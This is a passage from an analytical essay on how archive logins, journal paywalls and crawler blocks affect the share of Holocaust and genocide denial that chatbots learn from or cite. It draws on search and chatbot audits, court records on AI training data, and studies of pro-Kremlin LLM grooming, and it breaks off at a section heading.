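The Shoah Foundation wants to open its collection to everyone. In 2024 it agreed to give everyone in Israel full access through the National Library of Israel. eJewishPhilanthropy's *USC Shoah Foundation gives National Library of Israel full access* reports that the foundation's director, Robert Williams, called the agreement a "case study" for opening the collection to everyone, which he hoped to do by the end of the year. A later eJewishPhilanthropy report, *USC Shoah Foundation inaugurates new Washington office*, still described worldwide access to all 60,000 testimonies as a plan for the near future.

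Restricted archives therefore can't explain a rise in denial sites' share since 2023, because testimony that was never in a corpus can't be removed from it. If anything, these archives have become slightly more open while newspapers have been restricting access.

Restricting access to testimony archives may keep denial's share higher than it would otherwise be. Suppose a corpus has three reputable pages and one denial page about a massacre in a small town, so denial's share is 25%. Adding transcripts from 12 survivors would reduce it to about 6% (one page of 16). The same 12 transcripts would make almost no difference for Auschwitz, because so many reputable pages already cover it.

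### Open encyclopedias

The institutions that collect testimony also publish a lot of material openly, including the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's online *Holocaust Encyclopedia* and the *Holocaust Lexicon* from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. For a question such as whether the gas chambers existed, a reference article is often more useful than an interview because it can bring together documents, physical evidence and many witnesses' accounts.

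The museum has used open web pages to counter denial before. Robert Ehrenreich of the museum and Michael Haley Goldman of New Hampshire Humanities describe the effort in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the University of Washington. Around 2000, people who asked early search engines whether the Holocaust had really happened tended to get denial sites. Neither the search engines' developers nor reputable institutions had expected the question. The museum expanded the forerunner of its encyclopedia and worked with Google to make its pages more prominent.

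Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman ask whether similar methods could work for language models. They don't measure how much the original campaign achieved, but its approach makes sense because adding good pages reduces the share of denial pages even if none of them disappears.

Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman report that visits to the encyclopedia through ChatGPT's links rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same period in 2024. They give no figures, and they can't tell how many people saw a link but were satisfied with ChatGPT's summary. Some of the rise may reflect ChatGPT's growing popularity. Still, it is good evidence that the restrictions on video testimony haven't cut chatbots off from the museum's most useful reference pages.

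### The case for opening more testimony

In his 2024 paper for UNESCO, Makhortykh recommends that archives, museums and memorials keep digitising their collections, partly to provide more data for training AI. He suggests that these institutions could also help developers understand the sensitivities and risks of using their databases. He says developers should train on sources from many countries and languages to prevent data voids, which are subjects on which a system can find too little reliable information.

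His best example is Liubar, a Ukrainian town where massacres took place in 1941. When researchers asked Google's chatbot Bard about Liubar, its answers included details from the much better-known massacre at Babyn Yar. They were wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part in the killing. Bard also sometimes made up quotes from witnesses to lesser-known massacres.

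The Liubar answers suggest that gaps in testimony may lead models to invent details more often than to repeat denial. Denial sites probably publish much more about Auschwitz and the total number of victims than about one small town, so a model may find no denial page to copy. But a fabricated account of a real massacre is also harmful, and a denier can cite it as proof that people invent these stories. Transcripts from survivors of little-known massacres would give models true accounts to learn from.

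Digitising a collection doesn't necessarily make it accessible to crawlers. The Shoah Foundation's interviews are already available digitally, but a login keeps crawlers out. Makhortykh asks archives to develop guidelines on what AI systems may use and how those systems should handle copyright and victims' privacy, but he doesn't ask them to remove access restrictions.

For many other collections, digitisation is still the main problem. In the University of Washington collection, Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes that major libraries typically have less than 10% of their holdings online, and archives and museums even less. Most holdings are also under copyright. She argues that models therefore learn from a skewed and incomplete part of the historical record. Her figures cover libraries and archives in general, so the proportion for Holocaust collections could be quite different.

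More testimony might not improve models as much as this argument suggests. A research group led by Todd Presner at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in the same collection that language models tend to produce standard stories with tidy moral lessons, even when their facts are correct. In the group's earlier research, models also left out important details and softened their descriptions of atrocities. If this happens because models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, a few thousand unusual accounts could have little effect on a general answer about the Holocaust. They should help more with a question about Liubar, where there are few common patterns to reproduce.

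Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who studies digital memory at the University of Sussex, thinks AI is most useful for sorting and analysing large collections and unsuitable for reproducing testimony. An archive could support sorting and analysis by giving researchers access to its data without putting every interview on the open web.

### The case for keeping restrictions

Consent is the strongest argument against letting AI companies train on testimony. The Shoah Foundation recorded nearly 52,000 interviews between 1994 and 2005, when no survivor could have known that a company might use their words to build a chatbot. Makhortykh points out that people often agreed to particular uses of their testimony long before modern AI, and that victims had no say over evidence their persecutors created.

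Archives can't easily go back and ask survivors for permission. Writing in the University of Washington collection, Andrew Dean cites an estimate of about 221,000 living Holocaust survivors, with a median age of 87. Nearly all were born between 1928 and 1946, so almost every survivor who was an adult during the war must have died, including those who recorded interviews in the 1990s. Their families could decide for them, but relatives may disagree.

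Many survivors also testified because they wanted the world to know. Toby Levy, a survivor in her 90s who recorded answers for a museum's AI project, recalled her father saying that she would have to tell the world, according to International Business Times' *'Tell The World'*. A survivor who wanted as many people as possible to hear an interview might well want a chatbot to link to it. But I don't think an archive can infer from this that the survivor would also want a company to turn the interview into training data.

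A survivor's permission to use an interview doesn't protect the privacy of the other people named in it. The Visual History Archive's index names more than 2 million people, most of whom never agreed to appear in an interview. A survivor may accuse a neighbour by name of betraying a family to the police. The foundation warns in its terms that interviews may contain defamatory comments and that it doesn't verify their accuracy. A model trained on the accusation could repeat it without that warning. If the foundation later restricted the interview, that wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from it.

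Jana Keck of the German Historical Institute Washington raises a broader objection in her essay for the University of Washington collection. The Nazis reduced their victims to lists, records and numbers, and she asks whether using victims as training material risks stripping them of their individuality again. Her main examples are image generators, which mix photographs of victims with millions of unrelated pictures. The objection seems weaker for a search tool that takes users to a named survivor's interview.

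#### Fabricated testimony and lost context

Open recordings could also help people fabricate testimony. A forger can use video of a survivor to imitate their face and voice, and make the imitation say that the gas chambers never existed. Restricting access makes it harder to imitate survivors whose interviews aren't online, but it can't prevent many forgeries, because thousands of interviews are already available after registration and others are on YouTube. Chatbots can also fabricate testimony without a recording, as Bard did when it invented witnesses.

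Makhortykh also warns that deniers may not need forgeries, because once people know that AI can produce a convincing survivor, a denier can claim that a genuine recording is fake. Alexis Lerner of the US Naval Academy, writing in the University of Washington collection, worries that chatbots trained on real testimony could create similar doubts if they produce falsehoods. These are good reasons for an archive to preserve original recordings and document where they came from, but it need not hide them, since a public original would make a doctored version easier to expose.

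A transcript also leaves out a lot. Yael Hacohen of Tel Aviv University ran three objects from the Holocaust through tools for image processing, handwriting recognition, translation and cataloguing. Benson (2026), in *AI could strip context from Holocaust testimonies, Israel study warns*, describes what the process lost:

- Eliezer Heiman engraved his family's names on two clay tablets while hiding near Kovno, now Kaunas in Lithuania. The software confused the letters with shadows, soot and flakes of clay, although the damage itself was evidence of how the hiding place had been destroyed.
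- Eva Schulzová, a girl in the Theresienstadt ghetto, wrote and illustrated a poem before the Nazis deported her to Auschwitz and murdered her. The software recovered much of the text but weakened its connection with the drawings.
- Sal Bramson drew his prison cell on a piece of cloth that reached his mother inside a shirt collar. The software extracted some of the writing but had trouble keeping the captions with the drawings.

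Hacohen chose difficult objects and didn't measure how often the tools fail, so her study can't show how much context a typical document loses. None of her three objects is a video interview, but a transcript of one can also lose context by omitting a long silence or a change in the survivor's voice.

She recommends keeping digital text connected to the original object, recording every change and marking uncertain passages. An archive can do this on its own site, but those connections are usually lost when a model is trained on the text. Her advice therefore supports using tools that retrieve testimony and show people the original.

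### Tools between open and closed

Zekher, whose name is Hebrew for "remembrance", is a small open-source project that tries to do this. It holds text from Yad Vashem's *Holocaust Lexicon* and the interviews that the psychologist David Boder recorded with survivors after the war. A user's question goes through three steps:

1. A language model searches the lexicon and writes an answer from the entries it finds, with citations.
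2. If the lexicon doesn't have the information, the model's instructions tell it to admit this.
3. The user can then listen to clips from Boder's recordings, which the model may not summarise.

An earlier version used survivors' testimony to answer questions. The developers changed this because the testimony contained some outdated information and the model could misrepresent what survivors had said. For example, testimony is excellent evidence of what one person saw, but it often doesn't give a reliable current estimate of the number of victims.

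Zekher can also connect to chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to query an outside source. The chatbot can then search the lexicon while it writes an answer. Zekher's developers say this feature is mainly for other developers because, at the time of their writing, the major chatbot apps didn't support such connections for free.

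A tool like this searches only a source that contains no denial pages, so it can reduce denial's share of the retrieved text to zero, whatever the share on the wider web. The language model may still have learned false claims during training, so its answer could be wrong even when the source is right. Zekher has published no test of how often that happens.

The same approach is also unproven for a restricted archive. The lexicon is already open, and Boder's interviews are a small historical collection. A Fortunoff version would need the archive's permission and a way to keep users from copying the videos. Zekher's future is also uncertain, since it runs on a hosting company's project address and appears to have no permanent one.

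Larger institutions have built more restricted tools. In September 2026 the education programme Echoes & Reflections launched EchoesConnect, an assistant for American teachers. According to Qazinform's *AI assistant launched in US to help teachers teach Holocaust history*, it uses a closed collection of material from the programme, the Anti-Defamation League, the USC Shoah Foundation and Yad Vashem. The developers expect this to make its answers more accurate than a general chatbot's, but the announcement includes no test results.

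The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York restricts the AI even more. Ten survivors, including Levy, recorded long interviews for it in 2024. When a visitor asks a question, the software interprets it and plays one of the recorded answers, so it can choose an irrelevant answer but can't make up testimony. The survivors also knew about this use when they agreed to the recordings, which avoids the consent problem with older interviews.

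Archives can also use AI without handing over the testimony. Yad Vashem's *Using NLP and AI to Keep Memories and Stories Alive* describes how the archive runs software on tens of thousands of testimonies to find names and places that survivors mention in passing, so that it can identify victims nobody has yet recorded. If the archive then published a checked page about each victim or town, crawlers could collect those pages without access to the original interviews.

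That would help more people than a specialised chatbot. EchoesConnect can give a teacher a reliable answer about a massacre, but it doesn't help a student who asks ChatGPT the same question. Unless ChatGPT has access to the closed collection, its answer depends on what it learned in training and what it can find on the open web.

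## Paywalled scholarship on genocide

Historians often publish their most detailed answers to deniers in journals and books that readers have to pay for. Museums' free encyclopedias summarise some of this work but leave out many of the measurements, documents and footnotes behind it. A paywall usually keeps crawlers away from the full text, but language models may still be trained on it because AI companies have bought scholarship from publishers, scanned printed books and downloaded pirated copies.

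### What a crawler can read of one journal

Oxford University Press publishes *Holocaust and Genocide Studies* three times a year in cooperation with the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, according to the museum's *Holocaust and Genocide Studies Scholarly Journal*. Anyone can read the contents lists. *Volume 39, Issue 1* (2025) has five articles, a research note and 12 book reviews, on subjects such as Poles who asked for Jewish houses just after the Holocaust and Finnish volunteers in the SS.

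Article abstracts are also open. In 2012 the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum said readers could see abstracts back to the first issue in 1986 but had to subscribe or pay for a single article to read further. In 2024 the museum reported that Oxford had also provided access to three special issues and five virtual issues, which are themed selections of past articles.

Several companies sell the rest to libraries. Lafayette College's library catalogue record for *Holocaust and Genocide Studies* lists Oxford's site for articles since 1996, Project MUSE for those since 2003, and HeinOnline for everything except the last three years. Each requires a subscription, so having more sellers doesn't make the journal more open to crawlers.

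Schweitzer Online lists a 2025 institutional online subscription to *Holocaust and Genocide Studies* at about €304, which an AI company could easily afford. But a library subscription is for reading, and Oxford University Press sells text for AI training separately.

The journal is also small. The spring 2025 issue has 130 pages. If every issue since 1986 were that long, with three issues a year and 400 words a page, the whole journal would total about 6 million words, compared with perhaps 86 million in Yale's Fortunoff testimonies. Losing it would barely change denial's share of all text on the Holocaust, but it could matter a good deal for an event that only one historian has studied closely.

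This paywall is older than the AI crawlers, so, like the testimony archives' logins, it can't explain a rise in denial's share since 2023.

### Free journals, author copies and summaries

*Genocide Studies and Prevention*, the official journal of the International Association of Genocide Scholars, charges neither readers nor authors. According to its *Policies*, anyone may download and copy its articles for non-commercial purposes with credit to the source. A crawler can therefore reach all of them, although a company that sells its model may need further permission to use them.

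Other journals mix free and paid articles, a model called hybrid. The *Journal of Genocide Research* lets authors choose open access, and the Max Planck Digital Library lists *Holocaust Studies* as a hybrid journal. There appears to be no published figure for the open-access share of genocide research, so nobody can say how much of the field a crawler misses.

Authors can also put copies in their universities' repositories. *Lived experience and the Holocaust*, Wachsmann's article on prisoners' experience of Auschwitz, is available in full from Birkbeck's repository and from CORE, which gathers papers from many repositories.

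However, repository copies can take a long time to appear. In November 2024, *Holocaust and Genocide Studies* accepted an article by Peschel in *Methodological Approaches to the Holocaust and Emotions*. The University of York added a record of it to its repository in January 2026, but the file was still under embargo. A crawler that visited then would have found little more than the title and two keywords.

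Summaries can fill part of the gap. *Tracing Interdisciplinary Research on Atrocity Crimes* (Wegener, 2025) reviews a 984-page Oxford handbook in seven open-access pages. Wikipedia's editors can also describe a paywalled article in their own words, and any developer can use the result, but it is unclear how much genocide scholarship they have covered. Summaries also tend to keep the conclusions and omit the evidence, which is what deniers will challenge.

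All these routes help a university group that relies on Common Crawl as much as they help OpenAI, if the sites let crawlers in.

### What publishers have sold to AI companies

Licences help only the companies that pay for them. In 2024 Taylor & Francis, which publishes *Holocaust Studies* and the *Journal of Genocide Research*, sold Microsoft access to part of its library for training language models. Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) puts the price at $10 million. Times Higher Education reports that the deal includes journals under Taylor & Francis's Routledge name, but it is unclear whether Microsoft received either genocide journal.

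The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* describes Microsoft's access as non-exclusive, with limits on how much text its systems may reproduce word for word. Informa, the publisher's parent company, expected more than $75 million from AI partnerships that year. Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI* reports that Taylor & Francis had a second customer but would not name it, so outsiders can't tell which company's models, besides Microsoft's, may have learned from its journals.

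Less is public about Wiley and Oxford. The University of Edinburgh tells its researchers that both have made multi-million-pound deals with AI companies. Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* is more careful, referring readers to a tracker of deals that Wiley, Oxford and others have signed or are still working on.

Oxford University Press said in 2024 that it was working with companies that develop language models, according to Inside Higher Ed. It now offers academic books and journals for both training and retrieval through *Academic Data for AI*, without naming any customers or journals. *Holocaust and Genocide Studies* could be included, but the museum may have a say in that.

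Publishers also differ over whether they ask authors first. Cambridge contacted 20,000 authors for permission, according to The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors*. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they had heard nothing and had no way to refuse. Cambridge's approach treats historians better, but it will leave gaps in what a model learns when an author refuses or never replies.

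### Books in the court records

Lawsuits have revealed more about books than the companies disclosed themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over copies of their work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built a private library from four sources:

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, a pirated collection | Early 2021 | 196,640 books |
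| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million copies |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million copies |
| Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions |

Libraries of this size probably included scholarly books on the Holocaust, but Claude was not necessarily trained on them. Anthropic's engineers trained each model on selections from the libraries, and the two selections of scanned books that the court mentions were each a fraction of the total. The company also resisted telling the court exactly which copies it had used.

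The court held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. It did not excuse the pirated copies in the permanent library. Other courts may disagree, but on this reasoning a developer could buy a historian's book second-hand, scan it and train on it without asking the publisher. Buying and scanning books at scale costs too much for most university groups, and this approach works less well for journal articles.

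Legal Newsline reports that Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, listed academic journal articles among the works that pirate libraries offer. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, reports that Meta took millions of books and articles from LibGen, Z-Library and Anna's Archive and used material from them to train its Llama models.

Meta's head of generative AI had first discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the talks stalled in spring 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg then approved the use of unlicensed material, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' argument that Meta used its first copy of LibGen, from October 2022, only to see whether the books made good training data. Chhabria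 called this a reasonable first step towards training.

These accounts don't show that either company trained on *Holocaust and Genocide Studies*. The pirate libraries may also contain denial books, since nobody vets them for accuracy, but no one appears to have counted them. Training on these libraries could therefore increase the amount of both denial and scholarship in a chatbot's training data.

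### "No holes, no Holocaust"

A well-known denial claim about Auschwitz-Birkenau shows what a paywall does and doesn't hide. SS men there dropped pellets of the poison Zyklon B through holes in the roofs of the gas chambers at Crematoria II and III. The SS began dismantling the buildings in late 1944 and blew them up on 20 January 1945. Because the holes are hard to see in the rubble, deniers claim that they never existed and that there were therefore no gas chambers. David Irving used the slogan "No holes, no Holocaust" in his libel suit against the historian Deborah Lipstadt.

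In *The Ruins of the Gas Chambers* (2004), Keren, McCarthy and Mazal used engineering, computer analysis and photographs to look for the holes. They located three of the four in Crematorium II, and five in Crematorium I at the main camp. The 36-page study appeared in *Holocaust and Genocide Studies*, and a German library catalogue lists the full text as requiring a licence. The abstract, about 110 words long, is open and gives both counts.

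A chatbot that found only the abstract could answer the slogan but would struggle if the user replied that the explosion had made the holes. The evidence against that claim is that some edges of the concrete are straight and cast, and the steel reinforcing bars end in clean cuts, whereas an explosion would have stretched the bars.

Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website run by Emory University, quotes these details from the study on an open page, *Auschwitz-Birkenau Gas Chambers*. The page adds testimony from prisoners who saw the SS pour in the gas, and an aerial photograph of 25 August 1944 showing four dark squares along each roof. Experts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined the negatives in 1996 and found no tampering, contrary to deniers' claim that someone added the squares later. The page is available in six other languages, including Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

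The study itself is also free online. Its three authors belonged to The Holocaust History Project, a group that answered deniers online. The group's *The Holes in the Roofs of the Gas Chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau* directs readers to a copy of the study on its own site, and the group stated in 2011 that it had permission to reproduce the study. Emory's page links to an archived copy. A crawler could therefore have collected the whole refutation without passing Oxford's paywall.

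The deniers' material is free too. Emory's notes link to an article by the French denier Robert Faurisson on the website of the Institute for Historical Review. Such links may make the institute's site more prominent to CCBot, though a few links can't matter much.

### What a model knows and what it can open

Suppose the free copies and Emory's page did not exist. A company with a licence for the journal might still have trained its model on the study, so the model could explain the cut reinforcing bars from memory. But its search tool would find only the abstract, so the chatbot could not check its account against the full study, and a doubtful user would have to pay to do so. If the same search returned Faurisson's article, the chatbot could read it in full.

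Paywalls therefore hinder search-grounded answers more than training, at least for companies that can afford licences or books. A small developer may lack the scholarship for both purposes.

A private library also doesn't help users check an answer. In the *Bartz* case, the court noted that software filtered what Claude sent to users, and that the authors who sued did not claim users had received copies of their books through Claude. Those filters protect copyright, but they would also stop a user from reading a historian's chapter through the chatbot, even if the model had memorised it.

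Some publishers sell licences that would give chatbots access to this scholarship. De Gruyter Brill's *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* distinguishes training from a second licensed use, in which a system checks its answers against databases of reliable text. Oxford's offer for retrieval would do much the same. A chatbot with such a licence could retrieve the full study when somebody asks about the holes, while its competitors could retrieve only the abstract. De Gruyter Brill also says it makes sure content is removed once a contract ends. Deleting a database does not remove what a model has learned, so the chatbot could lose the source and still repeat the claim.

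Free refutations of famous denial claims make most of this paywalled scholarship unnecessary. Deniers also rely on the *Leuchter Report*, in which Fred Leuchter, who had no training in chemistry, claimed that samples from Auschwitz contained too little cyanide for gas chambers. A second page from Holocaust Denial on Trial explains that the laboratory ground up whole lumps of brick and mortar, which diluted any residue on the surface, and that Polish investigators found traces of cyanide in 1994. The page draws on a book by the historian Robert Jan van Pelt, which readers must buy, and on his expert report, which is free on the same site. The Jewish Virtual Library answers all 66 points in a pamphlet from the Institute for Historical Review. It reprints the pamphlet unaltered, so a crawler collects the denial together with the reply.

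Much of this free material exists because Irving sued Lipstadt and her defence needed experts to answer him in detail. Most massacres have had no such trial. If the only texts about a massacre were a 36-page journal article, at 400 words a page, and a 3,000-word essay denying it, the essay would make up about 17% of the words if both were free to read. That share would rise to 96% if a paywall left only the article's 110-word abstract free.

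## Search results and chatbot citations on atrocity questions

A chatbot that searches the web can draw on a free denial essay only if the search tool ranks the essay high enough for the model to read. Researchers have measured how often search engines rank denial that high, but they know much less about chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans, reported in Makhortykh's *The Mnemonic Paradox*, 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans said they had used a chatbot to learn about the Holocaust.

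### Denial in search results before the AI blocks

According to Makhortykh's UNESCO paper, 8% to 14% of the top ten results for "Holocaust" in Cyrillic script promoted denial on Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex in 2020 and 2021, an average of about one per first page. In Latin script, which covers English and German, the top ten results contained no denial in 2021.

The figures appear to come from an audit that Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Can an algorithm remember the Holocaust?*. They ran 160 programs that imitate a person using a browser on six search engines in February 2020 and March 2021. Each program searched for "Holocaust" and saved the first 20 results. The researchers used many programs because search engines vary their results at random and adapt them to the user.

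Both rounds took place more than two years before OpenAI released GPTBot, so publishers' AI blocks can't have caused these results. Denial could evidently make up a tenth of the first page without them. Repeating the same searches would show whether that share has grown, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

In *Memory, counter-memory and denialism*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022) did a similar audit for the Holodomor, the famine that Stalin's policies caused in Ukraine in 1932–33. They searched for "Holodomor" in both scripts on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. They ran the searches from Frankfurt in February 2020 and May 2021, using agents that deleted their browsing data after each search so that one query wouldn't affect the next.

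Denial was most visible on Yandex in Cyrillic. Of the different top-ten results that the agents saw there, five of 15 promoted denial in 2020 and four of 13 in 2021, or about a third each year. This isn't quite the share that a typical user saw, because a page that came up for one agent counts as much as a page that came up for all of them.

The researchers counted a page as denial if it blamed the famine on natural causes or claimed it never happened. Most of these pages came from news outlets and social media, which a list of dedicated denial sites would not include. Denial sites can therefore make up a much smaller share of search results than denial pages as a whole.

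The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between scripts. Russia's official view of the famine probably means that more Cyrillic pages deny it, but an engine doesn't have to rank those pages highly. Yandex reportedly gives more weight to users' clicks than its Western competitors do, and it often favours pro-Kremlin outlets where Google favours independent ones. Since the engines draw on much the same web, ranking may matter as much as the number of denial pages.

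The Holodomor audit used a single search term and a single location. A larger audit included the Armenian genocide, with searches in English, Russian and Chinese. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022) outlined its method in *Hey Google, what was the Holocaust about?*, a conference abstract that reports no results.

### How a data void fills

In 2020, a Google image search for "Jewish baby stroller" returned pictures of portable ovens. Antisemitic trolls had probably coordinated to publish the pictures alongside that phrase. Google explained that its system mostly matches the words in a query to the words next to an image. Because no such product exists, hardly any ordinary pages used the phrase, so the trolls had almost no competing results to outrank. A search term with so few relevant results is called a data void.

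When few reliable pages match a query, the results can also fill with irrelevant material, and denial appears only if somebody has published denial that matches the query. Makhortykh reports that in 2020, 36% of the image results for "Holocaust" on the Chinese search engine Baidu concerned exploitation films and death rock music. When researchers searched in Russian, none of Baidu's top 50 images related to the Holocaust.

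The Cyrillic results for "Holocaust" don't look like a data void. At least 86% of the top ten did not promote denial, so other pages were available for Yandex and Bing to show. A void is more likely for a narrow query, such as a small town's name plus a detail that only deniers discuss.

AI blocks could create a void, but only in systems that depend on the blocked crawlers. Some large publishers block OpenAI's search crawler but not Googlebot, so ChatGPT could have a void on a recent massacre where Google has none.

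### Wrong answers about genocide are seldom denial

*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports the best-known test of chatbots on this subject, which is now out of date. In September 2023, the researchers put 74 prompts about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 responses with answers drawn from historians' work. Some prompts concerned killings of Poles and Ukrainians, although most earlier accounts describe the prompts as being about the Holocaust.

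The best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the historians only about half the time. Bard and ChatGPT did better on general Holocaust questions in English, at about 70%, while Bing Chat scored only about 20% on the same questions in Russian. All three were usually right about Babyn Yar and less reliable on the Lviv pogrom and the massacre in Liubar.

Many of the errors had nothing to do with denial. For example, ChatGPT answered that the Germans killed 30,000 to 60,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in September 1941, when the established number is about 33,000. The researchers didn't record sources, so the test can't show whether any answer drew on a denial site.

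In a newer study, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (2025), Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues put denialist claims directly to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Google. They asked nine yes-or-no questions about each of four atrocities. One was whether Jews had invented the Holocaust for financial and political gain. They ran the test in November 2024 and again in March 2025, when 96% of the yes-or-no answers were the same.

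| Atrocity | Languages | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | English, Ukrainian | 90 | 2 |
| Holocaust | English, German | 90 | 5 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | English, French | 90 | 10 |
| Cambodian genocide | English, Khmer | 100 | 20 |

(The figure for Rwanda is the remainder of the reported total of 37.)

These counts overstate how much denial the models repeated. Eight of the ten errors on Rwanda came from a trick question about Théoneste Bagosora, whom many consider the genocide's mastermind. An international tribunal convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy to commit it, and the models wrongly said it had convicted him of both. Deniers, by contrast, cite the lack of a conspiracy conviction as evidence that nobody planned the genocide.

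The Holocaust errors were mostly quibbles too. In German, Gemini called an estimate of 80,000 deaths at Majdanek exaggerated because the exact figure was 78,000. Two models rejected the word "genocide" in German, which writers in that language seldom apply to the Holocaust. The most troubling error was Llama's claim that the Red Cross had reported only 300,000 deaths in the camps, an invented report that deniers often cite. Llama did add that the figure was a serious underestimate.

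The answers about Cambodia are more worrying. Eighteen of the 20 errors were in Khmer. The models got about a third of the Khmer questions wrong, compared with 4% of the English ones. Llama blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide, and other answers portrayed the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. About 0.12% of web content is in Khmer, compared with 20% in English. With so little Khmer text, a few nationalist pages could make up a large part of what a model learns about the subject.

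However, weak language skills explain some of these errors. Mistral's model, Mixtral, often left the Khmer answers blank or wrote nonsense, such as "Angkor Wat" when asked who carried out the genocide. At least six of the 18 Khmer errors were Mixtral's. Ulloa and colleagues didn't record any sources, so their test can't trace a model's claim to a page.

### What chatbots cite

Nobody appears to have published an audit that lists the sources chatbots cite on the Holocaust and at least one other genocide, so there is no count of denial sites among those sources for any set of prompts.

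The closest evidence is a small check by the Anti-Defamation League, *AI Chatbots Uneven Replies Raise Concern*. Only two of the five chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, cited any sources. Those sources were trustworthy and included the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. One of the questions, "Did the Holocaust happen?", is an easy test because the museum has long answered it on the open web.

Conspiracy Watch, which monitors conspiracy theories, describes a project in which one participant, Stephanie Share, tested how several AI systems respond to Holocaust denial and distortion, using a tool that shows their answers together. Conspiracy Watch separately checked the quality of the sources chatbots cite on conspiracy theories such as the Great Replacement. Running that source check on the denial prompts could supply the missing count by directly measuring denial sites' share of citations.

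*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) covers about 28,700 sources that Perplexity, Qwen Chat and two versions of GPT cited on general claims. Most were highly credible. Perplexity was the most selective, while Qwen Chat sometimes used less reliable sites and cited the highest proportion of sites that nobody had rated. Unrated sites matter most for atrocity questions, because they would probably include both local denial blogs and the websites of small museums.

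In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' reliability, ran a more demanding test using state propaganda. They asked six chatbots about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, phrasing each question once neutrally and once as if the falsehood were true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Search engines left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

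The AI tools mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results linked to them. If denial sites follow the same pattern, an audit of search results would also be a fair guide to what chatbots cite. But the falsehoods tested were at most eight months old, so fact-checkers had had little time to respond, whereas historians have been answering Holocaust deniers for decades.

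Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled Claude, or reliable pages on those questions may have been scarce, causing it both to cite poor sources and to answer incorrectly. In a working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few, which suggests that scarcity matters.

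Chatbots can sometimes use sources in one language to fill gaps in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. A Polish or Ukrainian historian's page could help an English-speaking user in the same way. But when asked about the Armenian genocide, a chatbot that can read Turkish might also find an official page that rejects the charge.

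### Deliberate flooding or missing pages

Propagandists might get their claims into chatbots' answers by publishing enormous numbers of pages, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. Or chatbots might cite propaganda only when they find nothing better. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which explanation fits the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin sites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

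NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts and had included in its count some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts of their own to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They ran every prompt in four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers.

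Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The links depended heavily on the kind of prompt:

| Kind of claim in the prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

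The researchers conclude that data voids explain the links better than flooding does. They argue that if flooding had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

That inference seems too strong. A propagandist who floods the web will succeed first where nobody else has written anything, so flooding would also produce links on obscure claims and none on famous ones. The two explanations can both be true, because a lack of other pages makes flooding more effective. To tell them apart, a researcher could publish a reliable page about one of the obscure claims and see whether the Pravda links disappear while the number of Pravda pages stays the same.

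The audit shows that a huge number of bad pages gained nothing on well-covered subjects. On a little-known massacre, though, a single denial page could have the same effect as the Pravda network's millions of pages.

Crawler blocks could also matter, because a page that blocks the chatbot's crawler leaves much the same gap as a page that nobody wrote. Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create data voids artificially, but they didn't check whether reliable pages about their obscure claims existed behind blocks. There were probably few, since they chose details too minor for anyone to have debunked.

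### Whether a block costs a publisher its citations

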